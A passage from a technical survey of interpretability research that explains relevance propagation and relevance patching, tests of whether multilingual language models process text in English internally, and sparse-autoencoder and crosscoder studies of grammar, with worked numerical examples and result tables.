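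Meta published the code for information flow routes as the LM Transparency Tool, an interactive program that draws the routes for a prompt. Users can change the threshold and inspect individual heads and neurons along a route. The tool lets researchers outside the two original groups try the method without writing their own code.

### Relevance propagation in Berlin

Researchers in Berlin reached circuits from another form of attribution. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) dates from 2015, when it served to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. For a linear layer, the basic rule for passing a score back is

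$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j}\, R_j$$

where $z_j$ is the output of unit $j$, $w_{ji} x_i$ is the part of it that comes from input $i$, and $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has received. If two inputs contribute 2 and 6 to an output of 8, and that output has a relevance of 4, they receive 1 and 3. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what bias terms absorb.

Voita and colleagues adapted LRP in 2019 to measure the relevance of attention heads in translation models. But the original LRP rules work badly for some transformer operations. According to Arras and colleagues, an influential 2022 version had rules for the attention blocks but did not redistribute relevance properly through the feed-forward blocks.

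Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University of Berlin, derived a rule for the softmax that produces the attention weights, which the 2022 version had treated as constants:

$$R_i = x_i \Big( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a score before the softmax, $s_i$ the resulting weight, and $R'_i$ the relevance of that weight. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives nothing. The other 0.76 goes to a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is correct because a softmax produces equal weights even when all its scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. Earlier rules that assigned all the relevance to the scores could become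 numerically unstable.

Relevance passes through every neuron on its way to the input, so the method also scores the neurons in one backward pass. In one demonstration, the model completed a sentence about where ice bears live with *Arctic*. When the researchers disabled the neuron for this answer and activated another, the answer changed to *Desert* or *Candy Store*, depending on which neuron they activated. At least in this example, the scores had led to neurons that could change the prediction.

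Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, turned LRP into a substitute for patching. The team was mostly in Berlin but included Neel Nanda, and Jafari did the first experiments in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Relevance patching follows Nanda's attribution patching, but multiplies the change in a component's output under corruption, $z' - z$, by a coefficient $\rho$ from LRP instead of a gradient:

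$$\text{RelP} = (z' - z) \cdot \rho$$

Attribution patching and LRP differ most where a function flattens out. In the earlier example, where performance is min(z, 1) and corruption reduces z from 2 to 0, attribution patching gives an estimate of zero. LRP treats the function as multiplication by a constant. The function maps 2 to 1, so the constant is ½ and $\rho$ is −½ for the loss. LRP's estimate is (0 − 2) × (−½) = 1, which is correct. LRP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients need several.

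This result is exact because the corrupted value is zero. If it were 1, performance wouldn't change, but relevance patching would still give (1 − 2) × (−½) = ½. Integrated gradients would correctly give zero, because they also use gradients at points between the clean and corrupted values.

Jafari and colleagues compared both fast methods with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences from the Mary and John task. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for relevance patching:

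| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

The gains were largest for feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 and smaller for attention, where attribution patching was often accurate already. The experiments used no special rule for attention, so they don't test AttnLRP's softmax rule. Relevance patching was much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison. In a separate test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the circuits found with relevance patching were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

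### Two fast methods, two circuits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared relevance patching with EAP-IG on six tasks and five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The two methods' component scores had an average correlation of only 0.36, and their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. At least one method must therefore be a poor guide to the components that matter in these models, but the comparison doesn't show which.

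The complaint that information flow routes pick out generic components also applies to gradient-based circuits. Disabling a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. For relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. These circuits consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and the tasks shared many of the blocks.

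Dividing the blocks into neurons made the circuits more specific, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of each example's circuit, compared with 89% for whole components under EAP-IG and 78% under relevance patching. Li and Subramani conclude that whole components are too coarse to isolate one task's mechanism, while single neurons are too fine to describe the task in general.

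## Do multilingual models work in English inside?

The comparison based on information flow routes found that the multilingual model BLOOM-560M uses many of the same attention heads for a task in English and in Chinese. Those heads have to process hidden states from text in either language, so the middle of the network may use a common format. A popular guess is that this format is English. A 2023 article on the Estonian news site ERR, for example, described a language model as thinking in English and translating into Estonian at the last moment.

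That description combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that middle-layer states decode to English words when a researcher applies the unembedding to them. The second is that an English direction in those states causes the model to write in a particular language. The third and strongest is that the model reasons in English, whatever the language of the prompt.

### From *fleur* to 花

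In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) at EPFL set out to measure whether multilingual models work in English internally, rather than guess. They studied Meta's Llama 2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up 89.70% of the training text. German made up only 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%, but the training text had two trillion tokens, so this still came to 3.4 billion tokens of German and 2.6 billion of Chinese.

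The main task was translation. A prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word *fleur* ("flower"), and stopped where the Chinese translation should begin. The correct next token is 花. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so at every layer they only had to read two probabilities, in this case those of 花 and *flower*. A second task was to repeat a Chinese word, and a third was to fill a gap in a sentence. They ran the same tasks in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as their English translation.

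To get these probabilities, they applied the logit lens to the last token's hidden state $h$ after each layer $\ell$. A more refined tool, the tuned lens, first applies a correction $A_\ell h + b_\ell$, trained separately for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction. It usually gives cleaner readings, but Wendler and colleagues rejected it because this training would hide the intermediate English they were looking for. For example, if a state in layer 60 favours *flower* but such states lead to a final prediction of 花, the tuned lens is trained to decode the state as 花.

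In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, *flower* rose sharply and then declined. Meanwhile, 花 rose slowly, overtook *flower* and jumped in the last five layers. All three model sizes showed this pattern.

Even when the model only had to repeat a word, it went through English in most languages. Chinese was the exception, since the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English word or faster. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model could go straight to the right token more easily in Chinese because all of the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. But tokenization can't fully explain the detour through English, because the model also took it in the translation task, where the Chinese words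 were single tokens too.

### How much of a state is about words

The logit lens shows only the part of a hidden state that affects word scores. A state can also have a large component at right angles to the unembedding's word vectors. Later layers can read this component, but the lens is blind to it. To estimate how much of a state the lens misses, Wendler and colleagues defined its token energy:

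$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t \, \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t} \, \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

Here $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and all the unembedding vectors. The denominator is the same average between the unembedding vectors themselves, so a typical unembedding vector has an energy of about 1.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has two words with the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A state of (0.6, 0, 0.8) has squared cosines of 0.36 and 0 with these vectors, which average 0.18. Dividing by the denominator, ½, gives an $E^2$ of 0.36, so the energy is 0.6. The 0.8 in the third dimension has no effect on either word's score. A state of (0, 0, 1) would have an energy of zero.

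In the 80-layer model, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so complete uncertainty would be about 15 bits. The lens therefore shows almost nothing in the first phase and a fairly definite English word in the second, although the state is barely more aligned with the word vectors than in the first phase.

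These two facts are compatible because the hidden states are long vectors. In this model, their length is about 90 and that of the word vectors is about 1.5, so a word's logit is roughly 135 times the cosine. If a state had a cosine of 0.10 with *flower* and 0.05 with 花, the logits would be 13.5 and 6.75, and *flower* would be over 800 times as probable. A small tilt towards English is therefore enough for the lens to give English nearly all the probability.

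Wendler and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 doesn't translate into English words before answering. They propose that it works in three phases. The first assembles tokens into larger units of meaning. In the second, the state is in a "concept space", where it represents the idea of a flower together with other information, such as the language of the answer. On their account, English is still a pivot in meaning, because the model saw so much more English than Chinese that its concepts lie closer to English words. The last phase turns the concept into a Chinese word and drops the information it no longer needs, which would explain why the energy rises.

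The low token energy shows that a middle-layer state contains much more than an English word. The rest could be a concept that belongs to no language, but it could also be information about the task, the position or the next steps of the computation. Wendler and colleagues say they know little about the structure of the concept space, and offer it as a model consistent with their measurements. They studied very simple tasks and mostly one family of models, although Mistral-7B behaved the same way.

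### Moving a concept between prompts

The logit lens only shows hidden states, so the next step was to change them. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) did this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* by patching hidden states from one translation prompt into another. They did the work at EPFL, presented it at a workshop in 2024 and published it at the ACL conference in 2025.

One prompt asked Llama 2-7B to translate the German word for *book* into Italian. The other asked it to translate the French word for *lemon* into Chinese. The researchers took the state of the last token in the first prompt after a given layer and put it in the same place in the second. The layers above could still read the rest of the second prompt, so they could fill in whatever the patched state lacked. There are four possible answers:

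| Answer | What the patched state carried | Layers where this happened |
|---|---|---|
| *lemon* in Chinese | neither the language nor the concept | 0–11 |
| *lemon* in Italian | the language only | 12–16 |
| *book* in Italian | both | 17–31 |
| *book* in Chinese | the concept only | none |

The last token therefore receives the output language first and the concept a few layers later. This order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the reverse order when models recalled facts.

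Language and concept might still be separable even though the model hadn't answered *book* in Chinese, because at that position the language had always appeared in earlier layers than the concept. The researchers tried again at the last token of the word to be translated, where the concept should be and the instruction to write Italian matters less. They replaced that token's state in a chosen layer and all later ones. When the first replaced layer was 15 or earlier, the model answered *book* in Chinese.

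Two explanations remained. The model may store a concept in a form that all languages share, then express it in the language of the answer. Or it may store the German and French versions of a concept differently and have a separate way of translating between each pair of languages. For ten languages, the second explanation would require up to 90 mechanisms, while shared concepts would require only ten, one for each output language. Moving a single state should work in either case, because even without shared concepts, the state for a German word might trigger German-to-Chinese translation.

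Averaging separates them. The researchers ran five prompts about the same concept, with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and a different output language each time. They averaged the five states and patched the result into the prompt for translating French into Chinese. If a state is the sum of a shared concept $z_C$ and a part $z_{\ell_i}$ for its language, the average is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

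Averaging preserves the whole concept and blends only the language part. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average would be a mixture that matches none of them, and a mechanism for one language pair should work poorly with it.

The probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging can also help by cancelling out the quirks of individual prompts, so the researchers tried averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages and found no improvement. They compare the effect of averaging across languages to a majority vote. For example, the German word *Schloss* can mean a castle or a lock, but the Spanish *castillo* can't mean a lock, so adding Spanish would favour the meaning "castle".

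Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in five other models, including Aya 23, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual. Llama 2-7B could also write a definition of a concept from an averaged state. These definitions were about as close to those in a multilingual dictionary as the ones it wrote for an ordinary prompt, or slightly closer. The researchers tested simple concepts, and they point out that words such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, might behave differently.

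This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't store the concept separately for each language, but the shared representation could still be English, or close to it. If Llama turned each of the five source words into its state for the English word *book*, the average of those states would also be the state for *book*, and the translation would work just as well.

### Whole sentences

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), of Oxford and Google DeepMind, argue that multilingual models work very much in English inside. They applied the logit lens to four models as they wrote whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. In a French sentence about a boat, the middle layers of Llama 3.1-70B decoded to *water*, *lake* and *sun* before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. The layers did not decode to English first for the small words *du* and *le*.

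Each model generated 720 sentences, and the researchers counted the words whose English equivalent appeared in the decoded layers. For Mandarin, the share was 71% in Gemma 2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1-70B and 41% in Aya 23-35B. Mandarin is the clearest case because none of its words are spelled as in English. In Dutch, a decoded *water* could be either the English word or the Dutch one. Nouns and verbs went through English more often than other words. Gemma was the least multilingual of the four models and Aya the most, but the models also differ in size and design, and Schut and colleagues don't claim to have separated the causes.

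They also tried to change what the models wrote. To make a text more about love, one can subtract the hidden state for *hate* from the state for *love* and add the difference, the steering vector, while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\,(h_{\text{love}} - h_{\text{hate}})$$

The researchers did this for 72 target words, with vectors from each of five languages. Vectors from English text generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language of the prompt and output. The researchers conclude that the models choose their topic words in English. If the representation were universal, they argue, vectors from all the languages should work about equally well.

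Another possible reason is that the English vectors are the least noisy. Vectors for the same topic were fairly similar across languages, so each may be a noisy estimate of one shared direction, and a model trained on far more English may represent *love* and *hate* more consistently in English. The result would then reflect how well the model has learned each language rather than which one it uses for its choices.

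A third experiment is closer to the EPFL view. Schut and colleagues took a question about a country's capital, asked it in two languages, such as English and Dutch, and mixed the resulting states. Accuracy with the mixed state generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages, and the answer could change language and still be correct. This suggests that the fact and its language are at least partly separate, although the models tended to answer in English.

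### Three readings of one state

All the evidence that middle layers look English comes from the logit lens. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), also at EPFL, tested whether other methods give the same result. They compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and a cluster model on the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages.

The cluster model doesn't use the unembedding. For each layer, the researchers collected hidden states from up to 100 texts per language and fitted one bell-shaped distribution to each language's states. Given a new state $h$, the estimate for language $\ell$ is

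$$q(\ell) = \frac{N(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} N(h;\, \mu_{\ell'}, \Sigma_{\ell'})}$$

where $\mu_\ell$ is the centre of that language's cluster and $\Sigma_\ell$ its spread. In one dimension, suppose that French states centre on 0 and English ones on 4, both with a spread of 1. A state at 1 is then 98% French, even if the unembedding turns it into *water*. The cluster model measures which language's texts produce similar states, while the lenses measure which words a state favours.

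In one test, the models read exam questions in ten languages other than English. The researchers let each model write short continuations from its middle layers, using either the logit lens or the tuned lens, and labelled them with a language-identification program. With the logit lens, much of the probability went to English. The tuned lens shifted probability towards the language of the question, as Wendler and colleagues had warned. The cluster model also favoured the language of the question and gave less weight to English than the logit lens did. For Llama 3.1, the logit lens still showed a strong English signal in the layers between halfway and three quarters of the way up, where the cluster model already favoured the language of the question.

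The answer to whether these models work in English depends on the method. Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right, because nobody can observe the latent language directly. They also didn't intervene on the states. The cluster model has its own bias because it learns from states labelled by the language of the text. It can recognise that a question is in French without showing how the language model processes it.

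Still, the methods do detect real differences between models. In the translation task with known answers, Llama 2 gave English words a fairly high probability even when neither the source nor the target language was English. This effect was weaker in Aya 23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, an open multilingual Swiss model that AlKhamissi helped develop. In Apertus, the probability of the target-language word also rose earlier. Llama 2, Aya and Apertus scored 28%, 40% and 53% on the exam questions, the researchers' rough measure of how multilingual a model is.

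The cluster model showed the same contrast. When a state in Apertus most resembled a language other than that of the question, that language was almost never English. Aya's states moved towards English for a few layers and then back. But multilingual ability didn't fully predict the pattern. OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English, kept the languages in separate clusters through nearly all its layers, although its decoded words leaned towards English.

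The two kinds of method also gave different results throughout training. Bayazit and colleagues examined copies of OLMo 2 and Apertus saved after about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens of training. OLMo's clusters were already distinct in the first copy, while its decoded language settled over the first 20 to 30% of training. In Apertus, both measures changed sharply between 20 and 40%. Training the models to follow instructions made little difference, although instruction data often contains less non-English text.

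*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026), from Georgia Tech and Amazon, provides more evidence on training data. The logit lens showed an English bias in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-32B but none in BLOOM-7.1B, an older model designed to be multilingual. However, BLOOM is a weak comparison because it solved fewer than 1% of the study's mathematics problems.

The first claim therefore holds only in a narrow form. In models trained mostly on English, middle-layer states often decode to English content words before the model writes in another language. This result depends on both the states and the unembedding, and it is weaker or absent in some models with more balanced training.

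### A switch to English before the content arrives

If English plays a causal role, putting an English-related state into another computation should change the output. At the University of Oslo, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested this in *Language Defaults Before Content*, using sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. Gemma 3 4B, for example, might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They ran the good translation, took the state of the prompt's last token after one of the model's 34 layers, and put it into the run for the bad translation. They changed only this vector, and only for the first word of the output.

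If the translation improves, the donor state may have supplied the content of the sentence or just a general push towards the right language. Qian and Scherrer therefore tested four conditions. The matched donor came from the same sentence, so it was the only one that could supply that sentence's content. The shuffled donor came from a different sentence, and the mean donor was the average state over all the good translations. In the fourth condition, they kept the original state and added the average difference between good and bad translations.

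The table covers six pairs of directions in which the good translation was into English. The scores are gains in chrF++, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a text matches a reference translation. The reference is in English, so the score rises when the output changes to English.

| Donor | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
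| Average difference, added | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, patching had almost no effect. At layer 16, all four donors switched the output to English, and it made no measurable difference whether the donor came from the right sentence. A single direction, the same for every sentence, was enough to cause the switch. Depending on the pair, 68 to 94% of the outputs ended up in English.

The content appeared one layer later. Qian and Scherrer isolated it by using seven pairs with the same target language, so the language could not switch. The matched donor's advantage over the shuffled one was 0.43 points at layer 16 and 4.43 at layer 17, where the matched donor improved the translation and the shuffled one made it worse.

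A reading test gave the same layer. The model received multiple-choice questions that it got wrong in one language, along with an internal state from the same questions in a language where it got them right. Accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. When the states were shuffled across questions, accuracy levelled off at 26%, about chance.

When the good translation was into a language such as Russian or Chinese, the output switched less often, and mostly only at layers 22 to 24. It switched in 44% of cases when the target language changed from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Rates this low are weak evidence for an exact layer, since a few outputs looked like the other language even without patching. But the logit lens points to the same layers. In ordinary translations from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had only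 5 to 10% of the probability up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33.

The order was the same in two other models:

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama, the first two stages are harder to separate because the switch built up gradually over layers 10 to 13, and the right donor already had a small advantage at layer 13.

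Qian and Scherrer call the first stage an English default, which goes further than the patching result. Their prompts end with the name of the target language, so each donor in the table came from a prompt that asked for English. Moving that request into another prompt should produce English whether or not English is a default. The contrast between languages supports the term better, because donors that asked for Russian or Chinese took effect much later. But donors that asked for German also switched outputs early, and in an appendix Qian and Scherrer describe the default more broadly as English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script.

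This may also explain why their order seems to differ from EPFL's. In Dumas and colleagues' experiment, a donor prompt with Italian as its output language changed the language of the answer before it changed the concept. Italian is a well-resourced language in Latin script, so it would belong with English and German. By the same reasoning, a donor prompt for Chinese should change the output language later than one for Italian, and reversing the two prompts would test this.

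The English direction was hard to break into interpretable parts. In Gemma, patching in full donor states turned 76 to 97% of outputs into English, but adding and removing a few hand-checked sparse autoencoder features left the share at 0 to 5%, the same as without intervention.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested for a default language more directly, by removing the language signal instead of importing one. For each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, he found the direction that best separates English from Chinese sentences. Pushing states along it at layer 18 made 99.4% of output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size. He then took Chinese prompts and set each state's position along this direction to its average over both languages. This changed nothing in the early and middle layers. In the last layer, the share of Chinese characters fell from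 89% to 18%, and the output shifted towards English. A small Llama model behaved similarly, and its share fell from 93% to 26%.

Since the average lies halfway between the two languages, this suggests that the models default to English when the signal is neutral. The evidence comes from small models, though, and from the last layer, where the words are chosen, rather than the middle layers, where the logit lens shows English. Strong pushes at the last layer also made the text repetitive, and the score only counts Chinese characters, so by itself it can't distinguish fluent English from damaged text.

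A single direction can switch a model's output to English regardless of what the sentence is about, but this is the only part of the second claim that survives. The direction encodes a choice of language, not an English version of the sentence, and it works before the content has reached the last token. It is therefore a poor candidate for where the model processes the content.

Retraining only the late layers can fix a model that answers in the wrong language. Tamo and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B often solved a problem but did this. With instructions in English and questions in another language, it got 60.5% of general-knowledge questions right but answered only 8% of them in the intended language. They retrained only the last layers, which hold 3 to 5% of the parameters, and the model then used the intended language over 98% of the time without losing accuracy. One would expect this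 if the late layers choose the language and the earlier ones do most of the problem-solving.

### Reasoning in English

These experiments concern single words, translated sentences, capital cities and answers to exam questions. None follows a chain of reasoning through the hidden states. Schut and colleagues use the logit lens to show which words come up while a model writes a sentence, and steering vectors to change the sentence's topic. These results don't establish their claim that models "reason in an English-centric way", because a model could represent *water* internally before writing *eau* without using English to work anything out.

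Written reasoning is easier to examine because its language is visible. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), agents that use software tools were given tasks in several languages, which they translated into English, planned in English and then answered. When text length was held equal, removing the English planning made the agents less consistent across languages. This effect was clear in the three models that used English most and absent in the one that used it least. An initial comparison, in which removing the planning seemed to help all four models, didn't control for length. Instructing the models to reason in the language of the task worked less than 1% of the time in two of them.

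Removing English planning changes what these agents do, so the planning is more than a habit of presentation. This is the best support so far for the third claim, but it concerns text that a model writes and then reads again, not a single pass through the layers. The Copenhagen tests of written explanations show that such text can also leave out what drove an answer. The hidden states behind an English plan may still represent its concepts in the shared form that Dumas and colleagues found.

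## Grammar in sparse features

A sparse autoencoder splits hidden states into thousands of features, and the researcher then looks for the ones that affect a behaviour. The researcher doesn't have to choose a property in advance, as with a probe. Since 2024, researchers in Amsterdam and at EPFL have used sparse autoencoders to revisit agreement and sentence structure.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

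Researchers use sparse autoencoders because single neurons can be hard to interpret. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, found one in BERT that responds to the meanings of songs, objects in containers and historical dates. For a hidden state $x$, a sparse autoencoder computes feature activities $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

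The encoder computes how active each feature is, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder adds up the features' directions $d_i$ in proportion to their activity. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which penalizes activity so that only a few features are active at once. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making activities tiny and directions long.

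Suppose a state has two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for plural nouns, (0.6, 0.8) for subjects and (0, 1) for past tense. The state (2.2, 1.6) equals one unit of "plural" plus two units of "subject", with a sparsity penalty of 3λ. It also equals 2.2 units of "plural" plus 1.6 of "past tense", with a penalty of 3.8λ. Training favours the first description because its penalty is lower, but the model itself may not use that description.

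### Two readings of one sentence

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) uses sparse features to study garden-path sentences, which at first suggest the wrong structure. Most readers of *The guitarist knew the song was too long* first take *the song* as the object of *knew*, then slow down when they reach *was too long*. Psycholinguists use these delays to test whether people keep one structure in mind or several.

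A language model's next-word probabilities indicate which reading of an ambiguous sentence it favours. After *After the politician signed the bill*, a comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, while *was* makes *the bill* the subject of a new clause. Pythia-70M gave the comma a higher probability than *was* here, but after *The guitarist knew the song* it gave *was* a higher probability than a full stop. People also find the continuation with *was* easier in sentences of the second type.

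Hanna and Mueller then looked for the features behind these preferences. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the difference between the two probabilities, which avoided a separate run for each feature. They kept 65 features for the *signed* sentences and 155 for the *knew* sentences, and labelled them all by hand from texts that activate them strongly.

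Most of the features respond to a single word, such as *the*, and are in the lowest layers. Some features in higher layers track sentence structure. One responds to places where a subordinate clause could end, another to the subjects of embedded clauses, and a third to objects and nouns in prepositional phrases. Some features have no clear meaning, and some word detectors influence the choice even though their word has no obvious relevance to it.

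To test the labels, the researchers switched the subject detectors on and the object detectors off at *bill*, and moved the end-of-clause signal back to the verb. Pythia then favoured *was*. The opposite changes reversed its preference in the *knew* sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on a larger benchmark of almost 16,000 sentences, including those the researchers had adapted for their study.

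In the larger Gemma 2-2B, the same kind of intervention had a less clear effect. On the *knew* sentences, it raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and cut that of *was* to about one in a billion. The full stop became more likely than *was*, but some other word had probably become more likely than either.

The circuits are also far from complete. Their faithfulness in Pythia was 0.20 for the *knew* sentences and 3.48 for the *signed* sentences, where 1 would match the full model. The second score is probably so high because the circuit omits many features that push towards the garden-path reading. Getting close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The interventions show that the labelled features can control the choice, but they leave much of the mechanism unexplained.

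Hanna and Mueller tested whether the model holds both readings at once by checking which of the higher-layer features were active in ambiguous sentences. On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active. If each sentence activated features for only one reading, the two averages would add up to at most 100%, so at least some sentences must activate features for both.

Probes trained to predict sentence structure also assigned some probability to both readings. This is weaker evidence, because in most cases they did the same for sentences that allow only one reading. A model can also represent two readings without having a mechanism that detects ambiguity.

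People sometimes keep the wrong reading after the sentence ends. They often say yes when asked whether the boy fed the chicken in *The boy fed the chicken smiled*. Gemma answered such questions correctly 71% of the time for the *signed* type and 83% for the *knew* type. Yet the features behind its answers barely overlapped with those behind its earlier word predictions (0.2% and 0%), and changing the earlier features hardly affected its accuracy. Many of the answer features simply promoted *Yes* or *No*, for example by responding to phrases such as *Of course*. Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither repairs its first analysis nor builds a new one. However, their method may have missed a new analysis because it searches for features that separate *Yes* from *No*, and those that do so most directly tend to score highest.

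### Agreement features during training

An ordinary sparse autoencoder covers one model. Two autoencoders trained on two saved copies of a model produce two unrelated dictionaries, so their features can't be matched directly. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for several copies together:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\, x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = \sum_i f_i\, d^c_i + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

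Here $x_c$ is the hidden state that copy $c$ produces for a given token. Each feature has one activity value for that token but a separate direction $d^c_i$ for every copy. If the direction has a length of 2 in the late copy and 0 in the early one, the feature contributes only to the late copy. The lengths should therefore show which copies have the feature.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how grammatical agreement develops during training. Their crosscoders had 16,384 features and were trained on the middle layer of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints around jumps in accuracy or changes in the hidden states. Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from about chance after 128 million training tokens to over 90% after 4 billion, then stayed level. For Pythia, they compared those two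 checkpoints with ones from 1 billion and 286 billion tokens.

Length shows that a feature is present in a copy but not that agreement depends on it. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's indirect effect, $\text{IE}$, which is how far setting it to zero would shift the model from the right verb form towards the wrong one. They then computed each copy's share of the total:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

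A share of 1 means that the feature affects agreement in that copy alone. The table gives the shares of some Pythia features.

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ending *-ists* | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| singular *woman* | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

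Features that appear early in training often respond to particular words or word endings, while later ones cover broader grammatical classes. Many features were important at both the 4-billion-token and 286-billion-token checkpoints, but new ones also appeared between them, even though accuracy no longer changed. The formula for identifying shared features ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another still counts as shared.

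Bayazit and colleagues checked the shares by removing important features one at a time. The shares predicted which copy each removal would harm more, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo, compared with 0.79 and 0.84 for the lengths. The crosscoder reproduced early copies better than late ones, so its description of the finished model is the least complete. When they replaced Pythia's middle-layer states with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the prediction loss rose by 0.03 for the 1-billion copy and 0.54 for the 286-billion copy. The larger rise lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 40%.

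Early in the training of the multilingual model BLOOM, features were often specific to one language, such as a detector for English main verbs. By the end of training, the ten most important agreement features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped more. Hindi shared few features with these languages, and the shared ones mostly responded to punctuation. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that Hindi's features stay separate because its agreement is more complex: the verb can agree with its object. But only 2% of the crosscoder's training text was Hindi, which may also have been too little for it to learn Hindi features well.

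### Features that only look new

Companies turn a base model into a chatbot by training it further on conversations. Researchers hoped to find what this training adds by using a crosscoder on both models and looking for features whose direction has zero length in the base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the L1 penalty can produce such features even when both models contain the concept. Minder was at EPFL, where Dumas had led the experiments on moving concepts between translation prompts.

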